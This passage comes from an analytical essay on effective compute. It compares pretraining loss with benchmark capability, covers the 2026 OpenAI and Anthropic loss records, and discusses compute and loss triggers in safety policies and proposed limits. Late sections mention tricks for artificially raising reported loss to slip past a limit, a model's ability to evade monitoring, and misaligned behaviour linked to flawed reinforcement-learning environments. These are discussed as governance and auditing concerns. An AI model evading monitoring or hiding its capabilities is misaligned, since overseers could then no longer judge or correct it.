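Ho and colleagues could not separate better text from better use of the same text, and the later experiments on LSTMs and transformers held the text fixed. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, varied both the text and the model recipe. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they picked an open recipe (architecture, optimiser and settings) and a public collection of text. The recipes range from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, and the collections from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and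 upvoted, to UltraFineWeb, a far larger collection filtered with a trained classifier.

They then trained models with combinations of recipes and collections, using up to 10^19 operations. They compared average scores on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy benchmarks, most of them multiple-choice, because loss on a fixed text would have favoured whichever collection most resembled that text. Benchmark scores are noisier than loss, so the pair repeated runs with different random seeds.

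At 10^19 operations, the improvement in text from 2019 to 2025 was equivalent to using 12.0 times as much compute, and the improvement in recipes to using 3.7 times as much. The two gains were largely independent. A model that adds one number for the recipe to another for the text explained 88% of the variance in scores. If the two compute multipliers can also be multiplied together, the 2025 recipe and text should need about 44 times less compute than the 2019 pair.

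An additive fit of 88% is compatible with a large interaction. Suppose a new recipe adds 10 points on old text, and new text adds 10 points with the old recipe, but the two together add 30. The combined gain is 50% more than the sum of the separate gains, yet the best additive model would still explain 95% of the variance among the four scores. Random differences between runs also lower the percentage, so the unexplained 12% could be mostly noise or mostly interaction.

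Separability requires a better recipe to be worth the same multiple of compute on every collection of text. Suppose the recipe adds 3 points everywhere. On text where ten times the compute adds 6 points, the recipe is worth 3.2× the compute. On text where it adds only 4 points, the recipe is worth 5.6×. So scores can be additive at one budget while the compute multiplier still depends on the text.

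The experiment is therefore encouraging evidence for separability at small scale. It is better evidence than the historical data because it deliberately combines each recipe with each collection of text. Patel and Han trained at several compute budgets, so they could extend the test by checking whether scores rise with compute at the same rate on each collection.

The 12.0× figure may be higher or lower for larger runs. Patel and Han expect careful filtering to matter less for large networks, which have room to learn from poor text as well as good. A lab that filters hard enough also has to repeat the text that remains. But larger runs need more text, which could raise the figure. Under the Chinchilla law, the best amount for 10^19 operations is about 7 billion tokens, so even OpenWebText, with about 9 billion, was large enough for a single pass. At 10^21 operations the best amount is roughly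 90 billion, and a lab with only OpenWebText would have to go through it about ten times. A newer collection would then help through its size as well as its quality.

The multiplier for recipes may also understate their importance. According to Patel and Han, much research on architectures and optimisers has gone into making large runs possible, by preventing numerical failures and reducing memory use. If the 2019 recipe breaks down at a certain size, no amount of compute lets it match a current model, so its multiplier is undefined. The LSTM comparison found a small example of this problem, as transformers were nearly impossible to scale up with plain gradient descent when the batches were large.

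### When the compute figure is wrong

In all of these experiments the researchers controlled the training runs and knew how much compute they used. Outsiders who estimate progress at the leading companies usually have to guess how much compute was used. That figure is the denominator of the compute multiplier, so any error in it makes the multiplier wrong too, just as errors in measured capital and labour end up in the Solow residual.

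Jared Kaplan, first author of the 2020 scaling law paper, is now chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. He wrote that public estimates had typically been too high. In March 2025, Willison (2025) had already reported Anthropic as saying that Claude 3.7 Sonnet "would not be considered a 10^26 FLOP model".

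Vladimir Nesov, an outside analyst, revised his figures within a day in the comments on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). He had guessed that the first models in the Claude Opus 4 series used about 3 × 10^26 operations. He now guesses that the network has 450 billion active parameters instead of 650 billion, and was trained on 60 tokens per parameter instead of 120. By C ≈ 6ND, that is about 7 × 10^25 operations, a quarter of his earlier figure.

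Suppose the reference algorithms would need 10^27 operations to match such a model. The old guess at the model's training compute gives a compute multiplier of 3.3, and the new one gives about 14. The model's effective compute is 10^27 in both cases, so the correction only attributes more of it to algorithms and less to hardware.

Errors in outsiders' compute estimates distort the measured rate of algorithmic progress only if they change over time. If outsiders overestimate every model's compute fourfold, each algorithmic multiplier is four times too small, but its growth from year to year is right. If they overestimate recent models more than older ones, they understate recent algorithmic progress. Suppose effective compute rises tenfold in a year. An analyst who believes real compute rose fivefold will credit algorithms with 2×, but if real compute only doubled, the correct figure is 5×.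 A ceiling of 10^26 shows the direction of the error in the old estimates, but not its size for any particular model.

Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Kaplan attributes the low compute to rapid algorithmic progress. An outsider infers that progress by subtraction from the lower compute figures, so it can't serve as a separate check on them. Anthropic is in a better position because it can train old and new recipes with the same compute budget.

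In a regression over many models, random errors in estimated compute make performance appear less sensitive to compute than it is. Later models tend to be larger, so the regression attributes some of compute's effect to the calendar year, which exaggerates algorithmic progress. Ho and colleagues limited this problem by using only models with known parameter counts and training data, but that excludes many of the most advanced recent models.

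The multiplier also depends on which operations an analyst counts. According to backslashN, Anthropic's figures include the reinforcement learning that follows pretraining. If an analyst works out the required compute from pretraining loss, then divides it by a total that includes reinforcement learning instead of by pretraining compute alone, the multiplier will be too small.

The compute multiplier also depends on whether compute is counted in operations or chip time, because numerical precision affects a chip's speed. Nesov's old guess assumed 8-bit arithmetic and his new one assumes 16-bit, which typically runs at half the speed on the same chip. His estimate has fallen to half in chip time, from 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 processors to 25,000, and therefore to a quarter in operations. This correction raises the compute multiplier twofold if compute is counted in chip time and fourfold if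 it is counted in operations.

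## Whether loss and capability give the same effective compute

Most of the compute multipliers so far came from matching models on loss, but people usually care about what a finished model can do. If effective compute is one quantity, two models with the same loss should also have the same benchmark scores. Outsiders could hardly check this for the leading models while companies published benchmark scores but not losses. In November and December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both released loss records, and some well-known models with the same loss turn out to have very different benchmark scores.

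### One scale for many benchmarks

A single benchmark is a poor yardstick for long-run progress, because early models all score near zero on it and later ones all score near 100%. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* joins 38 benchmarks into one scale. It gives each model m a capability C_m, gives each benchmark b a difficulty D_b and a slope α_b, and assumes

score = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b)), with σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

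A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%, and the slope sets how fast scores rise around that point. The team chose these values to best reproduce 1,324 scores from 179 models. The fit can rank two models that never took the same test, as long as scores from other models link their benchmarks.

This scale has no natural zero or unit. Adding a constant to every capability and difficulty leaves the predicted scores unchanged, and so does doubling them all while halving the slopes. The team fixed the zero and the unit by giving WinoGrande, a test of using common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. GPT-4 then has a capability of 1.60, which predicts 83% on WinoGrande, and GPT-5 has 2.65, which predicts 93%.

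The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses the same method with different units. On its scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 points and GPT-5 scores 150. One unit of the original scale is about 24 ECI points. The current index covers 264 models and 59 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*.

The index depends on which benchmarks it includes. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves, for example, would double its weight without any change in the models. The overall trend is fairly robust to such choices. The frontier rose by 0.55 units a year, and when the team refitted the scale 100 times on random subsets of the benchmarks, 95% of the estimates of this rate fell between 0.43 and 0.64.

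### From capability to compute

To convert capability into compute, the team assumed that

C_m = k × ln F + b,

where F is training compute, k is the gain in capability from more compute, and b stands for the quality of the algorithms. If b rises by Δb in a year and k stays the same, the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of e^(Δb/k). The units of capability cancel in Δb/k, so it makes no difference that they are arbitrary.

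It is hard to separate k from the effect of better algorithms. To do so, the team used three families of Meta's LLaMA models, each with four models that differ in size but share a training recipe. The average k across the families was 0.168. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year, which gives e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6× a year. The estimate ranges from 1× to 50× a year, depending on the family.

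| Source of k | k | Yearly gain in compute efficiency | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 5× | 2× to 10× |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 4× | 1× to 10× |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 20× | 7× to 50× |
| All models with known compute | 0.22 | 2.7× | 1.1× to 6.5× |

The last row probably understates progress, because a fit across all models attributes to compute some of the gains that came from better algorithms. The team also estimated progress without the formula, by finding later models that matched an earlier one with less compute. Those estimates ranged from 2× to 400× a year. GPT-5 came out a month after Grok 4 and roughly matched it with about a fifth of the compute, but it would be careless to extrapolate that to a gain of 5^12, or 244 million, a year.

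The Rosetta Stone study describes its estimates as higher than earlier ones but broadly consistent with them, including the nearly 3× a year that Ho and colleagues estimated from loss. However, the intervals are so wide that they would overlap even if the loss-based and capability-based estimates differed several-fold.

An appendix considers what happens if better algorithms change k instead of b. The compute multiplier would then change with scale, as it does when loss curves have different exponents. For a new recipe with slope k′, it would be proportional to F^(k′/k − 1). The team did not have frontier models at different enough scales to test this and assumed a constant k.

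The paper's table contains a hint that the assumption may be wrong. Taken literally, the slopes for LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1 imply a multiplier that shrinks 2.5-fold for every tenfold increase in compute. With four models in each family, noise could easily produce such a difference, and the team distrusted the LLaMA 3.1 slope. But some of the spread that the paper reports as uncertainty about a single k could be real dependence on scale.

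### Post-training priced in training compute

The b in that formula also includes the effect of everything developers do to a model after pretraining. Tom Davidson, Jean-Stanislas Denain and colleagues had tried to measure this effect separately in 2023, in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. For each post-training method, they estimated how much more training compute would have raised the benchmark score by the same amount, and called this the compute-equivalent gain.

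"AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining" surveys methods such as letting a model use tools, prompting it to work in steps, and generating several answers and picking the best. Most gave the same improvement as increasing training compute by more than 5×, and some by more than 20×. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training run. Because different methods helped with different tasks, the paper converts their gains to equivalent training compute, but a method's gain still depended on the benchmark.

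The survey predates reasoning models, which are trained with reinforcement learning to write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. These models raise the same problem of converting capability gains into effective compute, but on a larger scale. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that on three of four capability measures, reasoning models brought a one-off jump and then improvement two to three times as fast as before.

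### The loss records of OpenAI and Anthropic

Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that AI companies should adopt loss as a shared measure of progress. The post gave the losses of 13 OpenAI base models, which have been pretrained but not trained further, on a fixed sample of the company's own code. OpenAI calls this loss log-perplexity. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and more recent models have gone below 0.8, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026).

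Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to these numbers for METR. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast. A drop as large as the one from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 would take over three and a half years at the earlier rate and six months at the later one. According to Techkoll's report on METR's analysis, *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), other ways of fitting the trend give a speed-up of four to ten times.

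The flat stretch before 2026 may be partly a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports a concern that OpenAI did not correct for the new tokenizer introduced with GPT-4o. If that tokenizer encodes the same code in 5% fewer tokens, a model that predicts the code equally well would have a loss per token of 0.96 instead of 0.91, enough to hide two years of progress at the earlier rate. OpenAI also acknowledged that its sample of code was small. Mowshowitz still doubts that measurement problems explain the shape of the curve.

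The break may also have a mundane explanation. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then solved the problem and applied the research accumulated in that time all at once. If so, the break reflects one company's history more than a change in the field's rate of progress.

Kaplan answered on 4 December with Anthropic's own loss curve. According to Techkoll, METR thinks Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear than in OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat. The companies used different texts, so their loss levels aren't directly comparable.

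Converting any of these losses into effective compute requires a reference curve for the same text. Suppose compute varies as the reducible loss to the power −6.5, as it does under the published Chinchilla law. The improvement from GPT-4's loss of 0.91 to 0.76 would then correspond to about 6 times the compute if the irreducible loss of OpenAI's code is 0.3, and 74 times if it is 0.6. But when two models have the same loss, the loss-based multiplier between them is 1 whatever the curve looks like.

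### Models with equal loss

GPT-4o and OpenAI's reasoning model o3 are such a pair. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that their pretraining losses were roughly the same, but that GPT-4o scored 127 on capability and o3 scored 149. It attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning. Epoch AI puts o3 at 147, with a 90% interval from 145 to 149.

The gap of 22 points is equivalent to about 30 times the compute, using Cunningham and colleagues' slope of 6.5 ECI points per unit of ln F, or 15 points for a tenfold increase. On the original Rosetta scale, GPT-4o scores 1.77 and o3 scores 2.51. With the average k of 0.168, that difference corresponds to 82 times the compute, and the slopes of the separate LLaMA families give 40 to 480 times. These figures extrapolate a slope from ordinary models across a very large gap, so only their rough size is informative.

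Small errors in loss can't explain a factor of 30. Under the illustrative curve above, o3's base model would need a loss about 0.13 lower than GPT-4o's if the irreducible loss is 0.6, and about 0.25 lower if it is 0.3. Either difference is larger than the whole improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.

Comparing GPT-4 with GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later, supports the same conclusion. Mowshowitz sees little difference in loss between them, but Epoch AI scores GPT-4 at 126 points and its *AI capabilities progress has sped up* scores GPT-5.2 at 152. Because the tokenizer changed between these two models, this comparison is less reliable than the one between GPT-4o and o3, provided that those two share a tokenizer.

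Loss and capability can even rank two models in opposite orders. Mowshowitz treats GPT-4.5, a larger model, as the exception to OpenAI's flat pretraining record. That implies GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3, but its capability on the Rosetta scale is only 2.09, against 2.51 for o3. Rescaling the two measures can't reconcile these rankings with a single amount of effective compute for each model.

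According to Techkoll, Kaplan reports the same pattern at Anthropic, where large-scale reinforcement learning greatly improved capability with almost no change in loss. This is because companies measure loss on the base model, before reinforcement learning begins, while benchmarks test the finished model. Kaplan still calls loss an excellent research tool because researchers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

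### Progress at a fixed loss

A few pairs can't show how much of ordinary progress leaves loss unchanged. On 30 November 2026, Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimated this for models whose parameters anyone can download. The data cover 19 reasoning models with 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters, released between January 2025 and July 2026. Ivanov measured the loss of each base model on text newer than any of the models' training data and adjusted for differences between tokenizers. The next step was to fit

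ECI = constant + p × loss + q × release date.

The fit explained 90% of the variance. At a fixed loss, ECI rose by 6.9 points a year (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0). The open-weight frontier as a whole rose by 13.3 points a year, so progress at fixed loss was 52% as fast (interval 35% to 75%).

With the slope of 6.5 points, 6.9 points a year is equivalent to 2.9 times the compute (interval 2.1× to 4.0×). The ratio between effective compute judged by capability and effective compute judged by loss would therefore grow by a factor of about three every year, reaching eight after two years.

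Ivanov repeated the calculation on web text, code and a miscellaneous mix, with nearly the same result. This helps to answer an objection the philosopher Toby Ord raised to OpenAI's figures, that newer models see more code in training and so look better on a test made of code. However, losses on individual datasets did not always correlate as strongly as losses on the three mixes.

The date is a crude proxy for post-training, because it also reflects longer reasoning at the time of use and anything else that improved over those 18 months. If the measured loss is a noisy indicator of pretraining quality, the regression will attribute some of the gains from pretraining to the date, and 6.9 will be too high. Restricting the data to a single company could change the estimate a good deal, although the 52% stayed within the error bars. Ivanov is also unsure whether the result applies to closed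 models, or would hold if companies had to stop lowering their loss.

### Breaks at different times

If one quantity drove both loss and capability, a sudden change in its growth should appear in both at about the same time. OpenAI's loss barely moved in 2024, when frontier ECI began to climb about twice as fast. Its loss began to fall steeply in early 2026, but METR sees no matching break in ECI or in its own METR Capability Index. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes the method behind METR's index.

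Ten months should be long enough to detect an acceleration. In simulations for the Rosetta Stone study with moderate noise, the method detected a doubling in the growth of capability within two or three months. It also raised false alarms in 38% of simulations without any acceleration, so a detection does not by itself confirm that growth accelerated.

The comparison is not quite fair, because the loss data come from OpenAI alone, while the ECI frontier includes every company. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a discussion thread begun in 2024, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist splits the frontier by company. OpenAI's rate of improvement roughly doubled in 2024, and Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. Nostalgebraist suspects that both accelerations came from scaling up reinforcement learning, which Anthropic did later. The combined frontier can look smooth even when each company's progress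 speeds up abruptly, because the lead passes from one company to another.

On 5 December METR's Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich proposed another explanation, which Techkoll reports. Loss measures how well a model predicts one token at a time. On benchmarks, a model can write many tokens before it answers, and models differ in how well they use them. A company can therefore raise its benchmark scores by improving this ability while the base model's loss hardly changes. On this hypothesis, OpenAI's models differ over time in how much they rely on predicting single tokens well and how much on using many tokens well. METR published the hypothesis as a research note, which gets less review than its reports.

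The hypothesis explains 2024 well, but for 2026 it needs a further assumption. If base models suddenly improved much faster while the use of output tokens kept improving at its old pace, capability should have sped up too. Either progress in using tokens slowed at about the same time, or lower loss on OpenAI's code raises benchmark scores less than the sharp bend in the curve suggests.

If the hypothesis is right, capability should follow loss much more closely when models can't use the extra tokens. There is some support for this. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects evidence that lower base-model loss goes with better performance when models answer without written reasoning.

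### Several effective computes, or one and a separate input

Measured by loss, o3 has the same effective compute as GPT-4o, but measured by ECI it has at least 30 times as much. Someone could conclude that each measure gives its own effective compute and that neither figure is more correct, which fits the index view.

The alternative is that effective compute describes only pretraining, and post-training is a separate input, like fertiliser on a field. A farmer can calculate how much extra land would have produced the same harvest, but the fertiliser doesn't make the field larger. On this reading, o3 and GPT-4o had about the same effective compute, and o3 also had a great deal of reinforcement learning. Their difference in capability is then not evidence against a single quantity for pretraining, because the models also differ in an input that loss can't measure.

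This alternative is testable. It requires separability, meaning that a better pretraining algorithm must save the same number of operations whatever post-training follows. Suppose two base models reached the same loss by different routes, such as a large one with an old algorithm and a small one with a new algorithm. If both then get the same post-training, they should end up equally capable, whichever post-training recipe is used. Comparing o3 with GPT-4o can't test this, because the two had different post-training.

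Ivanov's regression comes closer. Its 19 models come from several companies and vary more than a hundredfold in size, yet a model's loss and release date predict its capability well. If it mattered much how a model reached its loss, models with similar losses and dates but very different sizes should have differed more in capability. However, companies that released models at the same time may have used different recipes, and a fit to 19 models does not rule out large exceptions.

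There is less evidence that post-training is worth the same multiple of compute on every task. Epoch AI found that progress accelerated with reasoning models on three of four measures. The exception was WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks that allows only five attempts and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning hasn't focused on such conditions. The WeirdML record before reasoning models also covers only about a year, so a modest acceleration could have gone unnoticed. The other three measures draw heavily on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers automatically and reinforcement learning is easiest to apply. Reinforcement learning could therefore be worth 30 times the compute on a mathematics test but very little on a task that nobody trained for.

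A statistical analysis by Greg Burnham of Epoch AI, which the Rosetta Stone study cites, also found that two numbers per model explain most of the variation in benchmark scores. One is close to general capability. The other, which Burnham named "Claudiness", is high for models that are strong at coding but weak at vision and mathematics. A single effective compute figure cannot represent both.

On balance, the evidence favours treating post-training as a separate input. It has a different history from pretraining, it changes capability while barely changing loss, and it helps some tasks more than others. A realist can keep effective compute for pretraining, but can't claim that it measures the released model's capability. The Rosetta Stone study's 6× a year then becomes an index of everything other than training compute that raises benchmark scores. If the loss-based 3× a year were exactly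 right for pretraining, the remaining 2× would come from post-training and the use of extra tokens. That 2× is at the low end of Ivanov's range for open-weight models, but both rates are too uncertain for it to count as a measurement.

It is also unclear whether reinforcement learning adds the same number of points to every base model. Suppose a tenfold increase in effective pretraining compute adds 15 points, and reinforcement learning adds 20 points to a weak base model. If it also adds 20 points to a strong one, it is equivalent to about 22 times the compute for both. If it adds 30 points to the strong one, because better base models gain more from it, it is equivalent to 100 times the compute there, and the multiplier depends on the base model. Ivanov's formula assumes equal gains and has no term for a difference. Patel and Han combined several training recipes with several collections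 of text, and the same design would measure the difference if it combined post-training recipes with base models.

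## What forecasts and safety rules take from effective compute

Forecasters use the growth of effective compute to predict how fast AI could improve once AI systems do the research. AI companies have used effective compute to decide when a model needs new safety tests. A forecast goes wrong if the measure doesn't apply under conditions nobody has observed yet, but a testing schedule can work as long as the company calculates the measure the same way each time.

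### Returns to research

Many models of an AI-driven research feedback loop depend on a number called r, which Davidson gives as

r = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency / growth rate of research inputs.

Every doubling of research inputs therefore yields r doublings of efficiency. The reason r matters can be seen in a model by the economist Charles Jones, which Cunningham and colleagues apply to AI. If A is algorithmic efficiency and L is research labour,

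growth rate of A = L^λ × A^−β.

Here λ sets how much extra labour speeds up research, and β sets how quickly new ideas become harder to find. When L grows steadily, A settles into steady growth at r = λ/β times the growth rate of L. Suppose AI systems then take over the research, and each doubling of A doubles the labour they supply. Replacing L with A makes the growth rate of A proportional to A^(λ−β), so progress speeds up without any new hardware if r is above 1 and slows down if r is below 1. In the curves that Davidson plots for r above 1, progress rises sharply 5 to 8 months after automation.

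Multiplying every value of A by a constant leaves r unchanged, but measuring A by capability instead of loss can change r a great deal. If research inputs tripled every year, r would be 1.0 under the loss-based estimate that A grows about 3× a year, and 1.6 under the capability-based estimate of 6×.

### Measuring the gain at the old scale

Many algorithmic improvements are worth more in larger training runs, which can bias r upwards. Davidson illustrates this with invented numbers for routed networks, which save 1.1× the compute at 10^20 operations and 4× at 10^25. A company discovers them when its largest runs use 10^22 operations, scales up to 10^25, and then records a gain of 4×. With fixed hardware it would have had to stay near 10^22, where the gain is much smaller. (Davidson uses 1.1× for this case, though a smooth rise between the two figures would give about 1.8×.)

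Measuring the new algorithm at the old scale corrects for this, and lowers the gain in Davidson's yearly example from 3.3× to 2.5×. Because r depends on growth rates, it is proportional to the logarithm of the gain, so it falls by about a quarter. An estimate of 1.2 would become 0.9, which is below the threshold.

Davidson still concludes that the effect is small and probably not a significant drag on an intelligence explosion. This conclusion rests on a guess that companies compare each model with their own recent algorithms, which leaves little time for compute to grow between measurements. The size of the correction also depends on how fast algorithms improve. If a year's improvements depended on scale as strongly as the switch from LSTMs to transformers did, tripling the compute would inflate the measured gain by about 1.5×. Correcting for that would lower r by 19% if the measured gain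 were 10×, and by 39% if it were 3×.

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* argues for a larger effect. Of the 21,400× total in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, it calculates that only 155× would remain if compute had stayed at 10^18 operations. The doubling time for efficiency would then be about 13 months instead of about 7, which would roughly halve r. Almost all of the 155× comes from the switch to transformers, so progress without that switch would have been even slower. The two estimates are compatible because Forethought's uses an old reference model, while Davidson's uses one that companies update.

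Davidson's correction leaves out another effect that Forethought describes. Larger experiments can make a good algorithm easier to find, because a gain of 4× is easier to notice against a well-tuned baseline than a gain of 1.1×. Retraining at the old scale shows how much the new algorithm helps at that scale, but not whether researchers would have found it without the larger runs.

Forethought treats scale dependence as a possible argument for an intelligence explosion as well as an argument against one. If each increase in compute makes new kinds of algorithm worthwhile, past progress is a poor guide to what researchers could find at 10^32 operations, and they might find much more.

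Forecasters need to know how much a company would gain from new algorithms on fixed hardware. That gain doesn't depend on which reference model they choose, so agreeing on one won't tell them how large it is. For the first steps of the forecast, it would be enough to have measured curves for the company's old and new algorithms near the scale it actually uses, even without a single efficiency figure that holds at every scale.

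### Evaluations triggered by a multiple

Anthropic's first safety framework, from September 2023, defined effective compute as roughly the compute a model would have taken to train without any improvements in training methods. The company would track it through measures such as loss on a test text, and check for dangerous capabilities after every fourfold increase. OpenAI set the multiple at two in its first framework, later that year, and Google DeepMind aimed for six in its first, in 2024.

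These numbers aren't comparable across companies, since each would have used its own reference model, but that hardly matters for scheduling tests within one company. Under the published Chinchilla law, a fourfold increase in effective compute lowers the reducible loss by about 19%, or 0.05 nats for a model like Chinchilla. An error of 0.01 nats would make a test somewhat early or late, but wouldn't hide the increase.

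Anthropic also limited the time between tests, to catch improvements made after pretraining. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), it extended this limit from three months to six in October 2024 because the shorter interval favoured frequent tests over thorough ones. The time limit was sensible because GPT-4o and o3 have nearly equal pretraining losses, so a trigger based only on loss would have missed the large difference in their capabilities.

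Even with both triggers, the timing of a full assessment depended on when Anthropic checked whether either limit had been passed, which it would do "routinely". A critic in the online discussion *anthropic rewrote its rsp* argued that Anthropic should instead commit to a full assessment at least every six months.

The version in force from July 2026 has no compute trigger. Anthropic now promises a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. It also promises a separate analysis when it releases a model that it judges significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, or within 30 days of finding that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. In the changelog, Anthropic calls the February 2026 version a comprehensive rewrite but gives no specific reason for dropping the fourfold trigger. It did give a reason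 when it dropped a related rule, a sixfold safety buffer, in 2024, saying that the science of evaluations couldn't support such a precise figure.

Effective compute remains in a footnote explaining one of the policy's thresholds for automated research. Anthropic would consider that threshold crossed if AI capabilities advanced twice as fast as before, plausibly because of automation, and the trend seemed likely to accelerate further. As an example of normal progress, the footnote combines 3× more compute with 3× better algorithms for a 9× "effective scaleup" in a year. At double that rate, two years of progress would happen in one, for an 81× scaleup.

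If compute still grew only 3×, algorithms would have to improve 27× for the total to reach 81×, which is three times their normal growth rate on a logarithmic scale. The example also assumes that 27× from algorithms advances capabilities as much as 27× from hardware would. The old testing schedule didn't need that assumption, but using the 81× figure to recognise an acceleration depends on it.

### A common limit on loss

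In November 2026, Pachocki proposed using loss to limit development as well as to measure it. Developers would commit to not crossing common limits, "based on perplexity and other measurements", until they reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). One possible milestone is a successor to current monitoring of models' written reasoning. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities when OpenAI's measure of loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70. At the 2026 rate that Cotra, Denain and Cunningham found, loss would cross that range in under seven weeks.

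A limit on a model's loss covers gains from better algorithms as well as larger training runs. A METR employee, writing in a personal capacity and quoted by Mowshowitz, prefers a loss limit to a limit on compute alone for this reason. A loss limit also makes effective compute unnecessary. If effective compute is calculated by inverting a fixed loss curve, a limit on it is a limit on loss in different units. Regulators can limit loss directly and avoid arguments about the curve's constants.

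They would still need to agree on how to measure loss. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic splits text into more tokens than OpenAI does, which lowers its loss per token. If a tokenizer produced 30% more tokens from the same code, a model that predicted the code as well as GPT-4 would have a loss of 0.70 per token instead of 0.91, and would seem to have reached the range where Pachocki expects transformative capabilities. OpenAI staff replied that they weren't making a specific proposal and that adjusting for this isn't hard. The companies could, for example, measure loss per byte on a shared text.

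### Gaming and post-training

Even with a shared text, a company could make its model's loss higher than it needs to be. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give an extreme example in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, written for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. A model that never outputs the letter Z has an infinite loss on any text containing that letter, but could still be extremely capable.

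A milder trick would also work. Suppose a developer makes a model assign 10% of its probability to a dummy token that never occurs. The probability of every real token falls by a tenth, which adds 0.105 nats to the loss, more than the difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Removing the dummy token later restores the original model exactly. Auditors would easily spot this, but Larsen and colleagues expect harder cases, such as a company that switches from next-token prediction to another training objective. They suggest that auditors read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model further to bring out abilities the company has hidden.

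The complaint about gaming makes little sense if effective compute is defined only as whatever the loss curve returns. A model with an artificially high loss would then really have less effective compute, and auditors would have no hidden amount to find. Auditors are looking for an ability that the loss was supposed to indicate. That ability must exist apart from the reported loss, although it needn't be a single quantity measured in operations.

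Kaplan also objects that companies could raise their reported loss. They could do so while giving up almost nothing, according to *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a report from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Kaplan's other objections are that a limit on pretraining loss doesn't capture gains from reinforcement learning and could push companies to rely on it more heavily, which Kaplan thinks could increase the risk of misaligned behaviour. 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that flaws in some of them contributed to recent incidents.

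A safety limit based on loss could block the less capable of two models and allow the other. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, gives GPT-4.5 a loss of about 0.876 and o3 about 0.90. A rule requiring loss to stay above 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5, which has a capability score of 137, and allowed o3, which has a score of 149. Faisal quotes Kaplan's conclusion that loss usually indicates a model's minimum capability, but not the maximum it could reach.

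Pachocki had already listed advances outside pretraining as a weakness of the proposal. The further post-training can go without better base models, the more serious this weakness is. If Ivanov's results for open-weight models also held at the leading companies, a loss limit could at most halve the pace of progress. The slowdown could be smaller, because a limit would give companies more reason to invest in post-training. Larsen and colleagues think it is plausible that post-training alone could turn current base models into superhuman AI researchers.

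Larsen and colleagues also warn that companies would keep discovering better pretraining algorithms while the limit was in force. Someone could steal the unused algorithms, or a company could apply them all at once if the limit ended. They still support the proposal, because a delay is useful even if some catch-up follows, and companies could improve the standard over time. They would like it much more if it also restricted algorithmic research.

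Kaplan would also measure the finished model's capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research, rather than relying on loss alone. Each measure could be a useful convention without being converted into effective compute. But agreeing on how to measure a limit isn't enough, because crossing it has to correspond to a real increase in danger. The evidence on o3 and GPT-4.5 suggests that loss alone doesn't track danger well enough.

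### How quickly a compute cap loses its force

Regulators could also cap the number of operations in a training run. They can enforce a cap without measuring effective compute, but they need that measure to predict how long the cap will work. Forethought discusses a proposed international agreement that would set the cap at 10^24 operations. Its drafters expect the compute needed for a given capability to fall by a factor of three each year. After five years at that rate, a run at the cap would match one that used 2.4 × 10^26 operations with the original algorithms. If algorithmic progress were half as fast on a logarithmic scale, as in Forethought's calculation for fixed compute, the run would match one that used only 1.6 × 10^25.

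Scale-dependent algorithms would therefore make a compute cap more effective and weaken the case for also restricting research. They would make a plan such as *AI 2040* less effective. Under that plan, training runs would grow from 10^26 to 10^32 operations by 2035 while algorithmic progress slowed. Forethought doubts that the slowdown would last, because larger runs would make the best algorithms harder to overlook. It argues that even a badly built transformer would now beat an LSTM by so much that researchers could hardly fail to notice.
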